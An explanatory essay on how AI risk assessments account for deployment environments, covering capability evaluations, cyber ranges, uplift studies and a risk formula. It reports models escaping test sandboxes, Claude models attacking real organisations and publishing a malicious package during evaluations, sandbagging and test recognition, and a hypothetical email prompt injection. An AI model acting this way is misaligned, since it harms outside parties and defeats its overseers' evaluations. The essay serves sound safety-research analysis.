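# How AI risk assessments can account for the conditions a model is released into

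## How risk depends on both a model and its surroundings

AI risk assessment means estimating how likely an AI system is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. Developers, governments and independent evaluators do much of this work before a company releases a new model. A large part of it consists of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could contribute to serious harm, such as finding an exploitable flaw in software. These tests hold the model's surroundings fixed, but people use released models in banks, schools and ministries, in countries at peace and at war. The technical, organisational and social conditions of a model's use make up its deployment environment, and the same model can be nearly harmless in one environment and dangerous in another.

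A coding agent is a model that writes commands and runs them itself. Suppose an engineer tests one on an isolated machine that holds only sample files, and asks it to clear out old records. It deletes the wrong directory, and the engineer restores the machine from a saved copy in ten minutes. If a hospital then connects the same agent to the network that carries its prescriptions and laboratory results, the same mistaken command can delete the afternoon's blood tests for every ward. The model hasn't changed, but patients need the data it can now delete. The hospital network also creates risks that the test machine lacks. For example, an outsider can send an email with hidden instructions, and the agent may follow them when it reads the message.

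### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers have long separated an event from the place it strikes. An earthquake does far more damage in a crowded city of unreinforced brick than in an empty desert. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) maintains the field's standard vocabulary. Its *Disaster risk* (2017) defines the term as the potential loss of life, injury or damage to assets in a specific period, as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity.

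A hazard is a possible source of harm. Exposure covers whatever lies in its path: PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a UN guide, counts people, infrastructure, housing and production capacities in hazard-prone areas. Vulnerability is the susceptibility of those people and things to damage once the hazard reaches them, and PreventionWeb traces it to social causes rather than to the hazard. Capacity is what a community can draw on to manage the damage. In the hospital, the hazard is an agent that can issue destructive commands, and the exposure is every record, machine and patient those commands can affect. A ward whose staff have forgotten how to work on paper is vulnerable. A technical team that can rebuild a server overnight is capacity. (Security engineers use "vulnerability" more narrowly, for a flaw that an attacker can exploit.)

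*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) applies this scheme to AI as Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, and explains it with a chemical plant. The owner can lower the hazard by switching to less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from populated areas, and vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. The paper adds that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". Nobody can multiply a model's hazard score by a hospital's exposure score to get a number of injuries. The product form does show that a very low value for any one factor limits the overall risk. An isolated test machine, for example, has almost no exposure, so even a severe hazard creates little risk there.

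However, the terms are not independent. PreventionWeb notes that urbanisation and environmental damage now affect natural hazards themselves, which makes the natural and human parts of those hazards hard to separate. The terms are even more entangled with AI because a criminal with a capable model, unlike a flood, searches for the weakest target. A poorly defended hospital therefore attracts more attacks and suffers more from each one.

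### Capability, propensity and affordance

"The hazard" is also too coarse a term for something as flexible as an AI model. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, divide it up. Their central term is affordance: a resource or channel through which an AI system can affect the world, such as internet access. With it they distinguish three senses of capability:

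- Absolute capability is everything a system could do under any hypothetical set of affordances.
- Contextual capability is what it can do right now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capability adds what it could do with affordances it could obtain from where it stands.

A system that knows how to browse the web has no contextual capability to browse while it is offline. If a system can browse but cannot add six-digit numbers, addition is still a reachable capability, because the system can find an online calculator. New affordances do not change a system's absolute capabilities, but they expand its contextual and reachable ones. This can increase the potential harm, as it did when the coding agent was moved into the hospital.

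Some definitions of capability do not clearly separate a model from its surroundings. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) instead ties capabilities to performance "in specific conditions". The difference matters when interpreting a failed test, because the model may lack the ability altogether or the testers may have given it too few tools.

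Isolation is less secure than it looks because it depends partly on what the isolated model can do. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

Propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, which usually refused to write harmful content although users could trick it into doing so. For an agent, the relevant propensity may be whether it stops at an access restriction or works around it. A permission authorises a system to take a kind of action. The hospital's agent might be connected to the prescribing system, which is an affordance, without having permission to change a dose. According to CSET, a policy research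 centre at Georgetown University, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to examine propensities and affordances as sources of risk alongside capabilities.

A threat model joins these pieces into a checkable account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and with what resources. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase mainly for cases with an adversary who intends harm. Bengio and colleagues define threat modeling more widely, to include any way a system could cause harm. The wider sense suits agents better, because they can also cause harm by mistake. In the case of a ransom gang, the steps might be that a group with no inside access emails hidden instructions to the agent, the agent reads them and passes on a password, and the group uses the password to encrypt the hospital's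 patient records. Every step depends on both the model and the hospital. The second step, for example, fails if the model ignores instructions in emails or if the hospital never lets it read outside mail.

### An expression for risk

Touzet and colleagues start from a definition by the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who in 1981 described risk by three things: a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Adding up over scenarios gives a compact expression for the risk of a model M in a deployment environment E:

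**R(M, E) = Σₛ P(s | M, E) × H(s | M, E)**

Here s runs over the scenarios, P is the probability that s occurs within a stated period, and H is the harm if it does. The vertical bar means "given", so both P and H depend on the model M and its environment E. M is the model alone, and E includes its tools and permissions. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, prefer to assess the whole AI system, including its tools, interfaces and supporting software. Either choice works as long as the assessor counts each component once.

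To illustrate the expression with invented figures, suppose the hospital's agent has a 1-in-50 chance each year of deleting important records by mistake, which would cancel 200 appointments, and a 1-in-500 chance of falling for the email attack, which would cancel 10,000. The expected harm is 4 plus 20, or 24 cancelled appointments a year. If the hospital keeps the same model but improves its backups, so that a deletion cancels only 20 appointments, and stops the agent from reading outside mail, the total falls to 0.4.

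The sum has weaknesses. It needs a common unit of harm and scenarios that do not overlap. It treats a near-certain small loss and a remote catastrophe as equal whenever their products match, although a society may reasonably fear the catastrophe more. It counts any scenario the assessor failed to imagine as zero. Scenarios can also depend on each other, which Touzet and colleagues say published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook. For most AI risks, nobody can yet fill in the values with much confidence, so the expression is more useful for showing which values an argument has left out than for calculating a total.

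### What a test in one environment can establish

Every test of a model takes place in an environment, E₀, which consists of the machine, the tools, the instructions, the time limit, and whatever safeguards the testers have left on or switched off. The test yields evidence about M in E₀. A claim about R(M, E) for the hospital needs a further premise that connects E₀ to E, and that premise can be false even if the test was flawless.

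The premise an assessor needs depends on the claim. To conclude that a model cannot carry out an attack in E because it failed in E₀, the assessor must assume that E₀ gave the model at least as much help as any attacker in E could. To conclude that a model will behave well in E because it did so in E₀, the assessor must assume that it behaves the same way in both. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, which is evidence against the second assumption. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models further to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable versions. Neither assumption supplies H, the harm, which is why Touzet and colleagues treat capability scores as inputs to a risk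 model and not as its output.

Even E₀ may not be what the testers think it is. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which its Claude models had to break into a fictional machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration that the testers had not noticed gave the models access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into the systems of real organisations. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed and ran it within about an hour.

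Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to this operational failure. Its follow-up that September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth incident and also found misaligned propensities. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and continued with the task although it could do harm. Both causes had to be present. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. An internal research model in the same position ended its attack once its reasoning identified the target as real, though it continued in most reruns. Seven runs across four incidents are too few to support a failure rate, but they show that a developer with full access to its own models can be wrong about both E₀ and M at once. Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

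Tests can also overstate risk. These models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that accompany released versions, and they were instructed to attack a target. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. This is plausible, but it is again an inference from test conditions (E₀) to deployment conditions (E). The company says that building tests that represent behaviour in deployment is an open research problem.

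### Three scales of environment

E can be divided by scale. The smallest part is the system the model is built into, including its instructions, tools, data sources, network connections and permissions. The next is the organisation that uses the system, including its staff, supervision, backups and purposes. Purpose alone can change the risk. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares an AI system that only scans and transcribes archival documents for a military with one in active use for military targeting. Both serve the same institution, but a malfunction could quickly become a disaster only in the second.

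The largest scale is the society around both, including its economy, institutions and conflicts. When an attack takes down one hospital's records, neighbouring hospitals can take its emergency patients, unless a war has already filled them. The police can pursue the attackers if they have the skills to do so. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring such conditions with national indicators. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate how vulnerable seven groups of actors and 14 sectors are to 24 AI risks, separately from how severe each risk is. These ratings are on a five-point scale, so they can rank sectors but cannot supply a value for H.

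The scales affect one another. Bengio and colleagues point out that competitive pressure may lead deployers to spend less on safeguards such as limits on access and permissions, so economy-wide conditions can affect how a single agent is set up. Different parties also know about different scales. A developer knows its model, a hospital knows its backups, and a health ministry knows how many spare beds the region has.

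Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling, and argue that no single research tradition is sufficient. The existing families of methods each address a part of R(M, E):

| Family of methods | What it tries to estimate |
|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | What M can do in E₀, and so which scenarios are possible at all |
| Uplift studies | How much access to M improves people's performance on a step of a scenario, against a stated baseline |
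| Attack-scenario models | P and H for chosen scenarios, worked out step by step |
| Analysis of an agent's access and permissions | Which scenarios the system around M allows, and how far their harm can reach |
| Sociotechnical evaluation | How P and H change once real users and organisations interact with M |
| Systemic-risk assessment, in the sense of risk that spreads through connected systems | Harm from scenarios that pass from one institution or market to others |
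| Measures of societal resilience | How much of H a society can prevent, absorb or repair |
| Studies of war, weak institutions and competition | How P and H shift when conditions at the largest scale change |

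## Tests of dangerous capabilities under fixed conditions

Dangerous-capability evaluations address the first question in R(M, E), which is what harmful scenarios a model could take part in at all. Evaluators need a threat model, a set of tasks and access to the model, but no information about where people will later use it. Many large developers now tie their safety policies to such tests. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the nonprofit evaluator METR, compares twelve companies and finds that nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has promised to add protections.

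### From a threat to a safeguard

Evaluators first choose a threat, then write a threat model for it with help from specialists. The most common threats in the policies that METR compared are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

Next they look for a capability that the threat depends on. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, uses "bottleneck" to mean an obstacle that keeps people from causing severe harm and that a capable model might remove. One example is novices' lack of the laboratory skill needed to grow a pathogen.

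Evaluators can't test most of these capabilities directly, because doing so would mean committing the crime. Instead, they build proxy tasks that require the same skill but do no damage. Multiple-choice questions on virology are quick to run but reveal little about practical work. A cyber range, a simulated network that the model attacks from beginning to end, is more realistic. Some developers also run trials in which people attempt harmless versions of the steps with and without a model, which the next section covers. If a new model scores consistently below one that the developer has already cleared, the Forum accepts this as evidence of low risk, and the developer can often skip the more expensive tests.

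The evaluators then try to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. A model trained to refuse hacking requests might score zero on a task it could easily do. Evaluators therefore use a version that rarely refuses, connect it to tools, and may train it further on similar tasks. How far they should go depends on the attacker they have in mind. For example, OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, mentions further training when the company plans to release a model's weights, since anyone who downloads them could also train the model further. Even then, OpenAI treats one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use.

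Evaluators compare the result with a capability threshold. OpenAI has two for cybersecurity. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. Because these thresholds are descriptions rather than scores, someone has to judge whether a test result meets them. The thresholds also include assumptions about the conditions a model is released into. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for instance, is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that becomes more outdated every year.

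Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards, which OpenAI requires before deployment at the High level and also during development at the Critical level. Safeguards can be triggered without proof that a model is dangerous. In 2026, after its Astra model performed well in preliminary tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It then strengthened the model's refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model past its restrictions, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The section on release rules discusses how such results should decide a release.

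### The inability argument

A low score can support the argument that a system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls this an inability argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) develops such an argument for cyberattacks. It links the risk models to the proxy tasks, the test settings and the results, so a critic can challenge each link separately.

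The argument is attractive because it can work without a description of the environment, which safety engineers usually need. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition in which a safety case shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of self-driving cars, which engineers assess for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. The developer of a general-purpose chat model can't list every setting in which millions of people will use it, but doesn't have to if the model cannot do something that every route to a harm requires.

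A small calculation shows why. Suppose an attack has three steps, and let each p be the chance of completing a step once the earlier ones have succeeded:

**P(s | M, E) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃**

If the first step is impossible, p₁ is zero and so is the product, whatever the environment does to p₂ and p₃. Suppose instead that the model completes the first step, breaking in, 90% of the time. The second step is to stay unnoticed. Suppose a vigilant company catches 90% of intruders in time, a careless one catches 10%, and the attacker turns access into money half the time at either. The attack then succeeds 4.5% of the time at the vigilant company and 40.5% at the careless one, even though p₁, the only probability the test measured, is the same at both. Crossing a threshold therefore supports a weaker conclusion about risk than falling short of it, because having a capability only makes a scenario possible,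 while lacking it can rule the scenario out in every environment.

The argument holds only under some demanding conditions:

- The step must be necessary. An attacker who can't find a new software flaw might buy a stolen password instead.
- The attacker must have no other way to complete it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written at a Washington research centre in 2026, pictures each actor on a ladder with some rungs already in place. No model can supply centrifuges or fissile material, which stops a novice from building a nuclear weapon. A state with an enrichment programme already has them, and may gain from a model's help with design or procurement.
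- The proxy task must be no harder than the real step. Otherwise a model could fail the test and still manage the attack.
- The evaluators must have drawn out as much ability as any attacker will, for as long as the model remains available. For an open-weight model, that could be forever.

The last condition is especially hard to meet. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes. One success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the testers stopped too soon. It is therefore harder to show that a model can't do a dangerous task than that it can, although showing that it can't would justify a stronger conclusion about risk.

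### Why evaluators hold conditions fixed

Fixed tests remain useful because a developer can run them before release, while it can still withhold the model. This is the last chance to withhold an open-weight model, because nobody can recall it after release. The tests also don't require the developer to forecast which hospitals will buy the model or how well the police will investigate crimes committed with it.

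Evaluators can also repeat these tests on different models and compare the results. AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and finishing 22 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later succeeded in two of ten, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. The difference is too small to rank the two models, but no model before them had completed the range. AISI has also used its cyber tests to estimate how far open-weight models trail the leading closed ones. It estimated a lag of 6 to 10 months from its 2025 tests and a narrower gap from later ones. Records of real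 attacks could hardly support such comparisons, because the victims, attackers and models all differ from case to case.

However, The Last Ones had no active defenders, and its designers had built in a route for the model to find. Success there did not show whether a model could break into a network that someone had tried to secure.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, to find out, and published the results on December 1, 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research, and nobody deliberately added a way to break in. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

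*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test network with three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management and research. Each model started on a machine with network access but no login for the company's systems. It was given no guidance beyond its goal, which was to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the main administrator account for the research part.

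*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in twenty, so the results don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds. But they leave little doubt about the capability, and AISI considers that they support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

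How far these results apply to real networks depends on the test conditions. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the success rates don't describe what an ordinary customer could do with the public version. They are more informative about an attacker who has stolen the weights or found a reliable jailbreak. OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate suggests that jailbreaking Astra takes some effort, but an attacker can try again after a refusal.

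The range also ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. An exercise by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which staged mock attacks on two organisations at the same time, suggests how much this could matter. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that a water utility quickly detected and isolated the intrusion, while a government body failed to act on its alerts. The utility's staff took affected machines offline within 20 minutes, but the attackers still gained control of the Windows domain at both organisations, according to *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (IntelFusions, 2026). Zero Energy resembles the government body more closely. A model that needs 15 hours would probably succeed less often against an alert security team.

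Even a low success rate might not be reassuring at this price. If defenders stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, an attacker who spent $168 on each of 1,000 networks would still get into ten of them, at a cost of $16,800 per network breached.

A misconfigured router gave the models extra access at the start of the test. They could pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services directly, without first breaking into the company's outward-facing systems. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether the models could break into those systems. It applies best to attackers who already have access to the network, such as through a stolen laptop or a bribed employee.

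Zorz lists several further conditions from AISI's technical report, and they don't all point in the same direction:

| Condition in the test | Effect on an inference about real networks |
|---|---|
| Windows protections for stored login secrets were off | Overstates success against networks that use them |
| Software updates dated from before September 2026 | Overstates success against promptly updated networks, less so against slow ones |
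| No cloud services | Leaves success uncertain at most organisations, which rely on cloud logins and security tools |
| No real users or neglected old systems | May understate success, since attackers often exploit both |
| No human expert steering the model, and a limited budget | May understate what a skilled or well-funded attacker could do |
| The goal was one administrator's password hash | Shows control of part of a network, but gives no estimate of harm |

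A second outside test shows that results can depend heavily on the choice of target. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, found that the model consistently exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". The same model beat AISI's network, which AISI also called hardened, in every completed run. Both results can be right because "hardened" has no fixed meaning, though OpenAI's Critical threshold also relies on the word.

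### Can misuse risk be read off a model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think much of this testing is based on the false assumption that safety is a property of the model itself. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they argue that, with a few exceptions, questions about safety make no sense without a specified context.

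Narayanan and Kapoor's first example is phishing. A phishing email may be an ordinary note about a work deadline with a link to a malicious page. The model that writes the note is not shown the page, so a developer could prevent this use only by making the model refuse to write emails. Similarly, they argue, most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is general synthetic biology, and the hard parts, such as obtaining materials and keeping cultures alive, happen in a laboratory. A propagandist can request accurate news summaries and add the misleading framing afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor see no point in testing whether a model can be misused, since "the answer is always yes". They conclude that testing should give early warning of what attackers can do, and that defences against misuse should mainly be placed where attacks arrive, as email scanners are.

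The essay makes two claims. The first, that a model usually can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one, is about safeguards. The second, that nobody can judge misuse risk from the model alone, is correct whenever p₂ and p₃ depend on the surroundings, but it doesn't defeat the inability argument. A model that can't complete a step an attacker needs it for is harmless by that route in any setting where the attacker still needs the help. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), makes the more practical point that some safety measures work best at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful.

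A stronger objection is that some capabilities are dangerous in nearly every plausible environment. The environment matters in the phishing example because the attacker has to supply so much besides the email. Each further step that a model can do itself removes an obstacle the environment might have posed. If a model can break into a secured network when given only a goal, an attack requires only someone willing to use it, a few hundred dollars and a network within reach, and few countries lack any of these. It would be reckless to release such a model on the assumption that every network is defended well enough to stop it.

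Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipated this. Their example of a capability that calls for early warning was a system that could automate a complex attack chain, from researching a victim to hiding the traces. Zero Energy tested only part of such a chain, but it gives the kind of warning they wanted. Their argument remains much stronger for biology, where CSIS finds that access to materials and laboratories still limits what a model can do for a novice. For autonomous hacking, the environment still strongly affects who gets hurt and how badly, but it is no longer plausible that the danger depends mostly on what the attacker contributes.

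### When models recognise tests

All of these inferences become less secure if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. This is a practical concern, since Bengio and colleagues found that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts. One form of this behavior is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation.

Sandbagging directly threatens the inability argument, because a model with a low score might have failed on purpose. It casts much less doubt on the Zero Energy result, because a model can't fake a success, and the Astra models recovered the password hash whatever they took the network to be. But a model's willingness to attack may depend on what it believes about the test. It might attack a simulated company because it regards the task as an exercise, and stop if it believed the company was real. Or it might behave well only while it suspects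 that someone is watching.

An agent's behaviour in a test can be hard to interpret even with a full record. In 2026, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, for 122 runs in all, and some of the agents acted on the real internet. According to Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the models at one point seemed to recognise that they were dealing with "real GitHub", the code-sharing site. The agents also took other unsanctioned actions, but AISI noted that nobody had explicitly told them what was off limits online. The models may have disregarded the difference between a test and the real world, or assumed that the exercise extended to real sites.

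To check for sandbagging, the Frontier Model Forum recommends repeating a test with varied prompts and comparing different kinds of assessment, to see whether a low score reflects inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance. The EU's Code of Practice, as METR quotes it, tells developers to minimise the risk of deception during evaluations, with methods that include further training and changes to the tools and computing time a model gets. If training on a few examples produces a sudden jump in performance, the model may have had the skill all along. The absence of a jump is weaker evidence that the model lacked the skill, since the training may have been inadequate.

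Evaluators could also make tests harder to tell apart from ordinary use, but more realistic tests are harder to contain. For example, connecting a test environment to the live internet gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested, but also lets it affect real people. CSIS argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce military systems, advanced laboratories or real crises, and that evaluators should not try to do so after the recent escapes from test environments.

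## Measuring how much a model helps the people who use it

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do when specialists operate it. For many harms, however, a person has to understand the model's advice and carry it out, so an assessor also needs to know how much further that person gets with the model than without it. Researchers call this improvement uplift. For a group of people G attempting a task, it is

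**U = P(success | G, model) − P(success | G, baseline)**

In the three-step attack of the previous section, an uplift study would estimate how much access to the model raises one of the three probabilities. The study needs participants who resemble the people in the threat model, a harmless task that resembles the step, and a baseline, which is what the group could have used instead of the model, such as internet search.

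Some researchers report a ratio instead of a difference. If a model raises a success rate from 1% to 3%, it triples the rate, but 97 people in 100 still fail. Either the ratio or the difference can mislead a reader who doesn't know the baseline rate.

### Why a comparison group is necessary

A benchmark score can't replace an uplift study. For example, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. That score shows the model can answer questions written by experts, but a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Even a good answer adds little if the novice could have learned the same thing from a video.

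In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys Insights measured both the quality of a model's help and its effect. They had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some using a pre-release model and others using only internet search. Nobody carried out a plan. Specialists who didn't know which plans a model had helped with rated between 19% and 69% of the model-assisted work, depending on the field, as expert-level instruction. But the model produced what the researchers defined as material uplift only for radiological attacks.

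The comparison group also has to resemble the group that gets the model. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour contest in which 120 teams with AI agents completed challenges at a higher rate than 958 human-only teams. But the teams chose how to enter, and people who build hacking agents may be better hackers to begin with. Randomly assigning who gets the model solves this problem, because differences in skill and motivation then balance out on average, including differences that nobody measured.

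Researchers running a randomised trial still have to decide who should take part and what counts as success. Results from biology undergraduates may not apply to people who have never worked in a lab, and a model might help people finish sooner without helping more of them finish. Researchers should choose the main outcome in advance, because with enough outcomes to choose from, one will look impressive by chance. They also need enough statistical power, which is the probability that a study detects a real effect of a given size. Power depends on the number of participants and how often they succeed. If almost everyone fails with or without the model, even a large trial yields too few successes to compare.

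### A trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports what was then the largest trial of uplift in a physical biology laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to an internet arm, which could search and read websites but not use language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

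The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, which were handling small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. They received safety training but no instruction in the methods, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could repeat a task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completion of the three middle tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus).

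Four people in the model arm completed all three, compared with five in the internet arm. The table shows the results with 95% confidence intervals. Some task rates were calculated from the published differences and ratios.

| Outcome | Internet arm | Model arm | Difference in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
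| Handling liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring genetic material | 6.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

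The finding of no significant difference doesn't show that the models gave no help, because the result is compatible with large effects in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the core tasks (a range from a method that captures the true value in 95% of studies) runs from a cut in completion of three quarters to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, at which about 150 participants would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate they saw in the internet arm, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

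Other measurements suggest that the models gave some help. The group with model access succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. After low completion rates weakened the planned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that access multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (Given the data and the assumptions of the statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range.) This is probably the best single summary of the trial, though the analysis was chosen afterwards and generalises from only five tasks.

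Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in growing cells was statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%). This evidence is weaker than it looks because people decided whether to keep coming after they knew which arm they were in, so chance no longer fully determined who was in each group.

Participants' impressions would have been a poor substitute for comparing the two arms. Over the eight weeks, people in the internet arm became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those who had a model became less convinced that it helped. Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

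### A study at the computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. The study used eight sets of problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people with degrees in non-scientific subjects such as English and film answered written questions, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience typically did one coding task each, either with models or without.

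Novices with models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets. On the virology test that o3 had done well on, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without models. Across all the sets, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and they grow faster than the success rate. Accuracy rose roughly 3.4-fold, or by 12 percentage points, which is still a large improvement.

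The assisted novices also outscored human experts on three of the four tests with expert results. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on the virology test. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. The novices evidently discarded or spoiled some good answers, so the measured uplift may understate what they could achieve by trusting the models more.

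With only ten people answering the written questions, one unusually able or careless participant could noticeably shift the results. The conditions alternated in a fixed order rather than at random. The participants were novices in biology, but some had experience evaluating and prompting language models.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies offered many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain much of the gap. The laboratory results only partly support the more obvious explanation, that laboratory work takes practical skill a chatbot can't supply. Growing cells depends heavily on technique, yet models seemed to help most with that task. Assembling DNA went badly partly because the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. People who used them requested the correct materials at about the same rate as people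 who didn't.

Time may matter as well. The laboratory participants had up to 156 hours, which gave someone with only a search engine a chance to catch up. Most of the written questions allowed 90 minutes, so quick access to an answer was more useful. Scoring also differed. One mistake can ruin a long laboratory procedure, while a participant in the computer study could get one question wrong and still get the next one right. The participants also had different backgrounds. Half of those in the laboratory came from biological sciences and may have needed less explanation than a film graduate.

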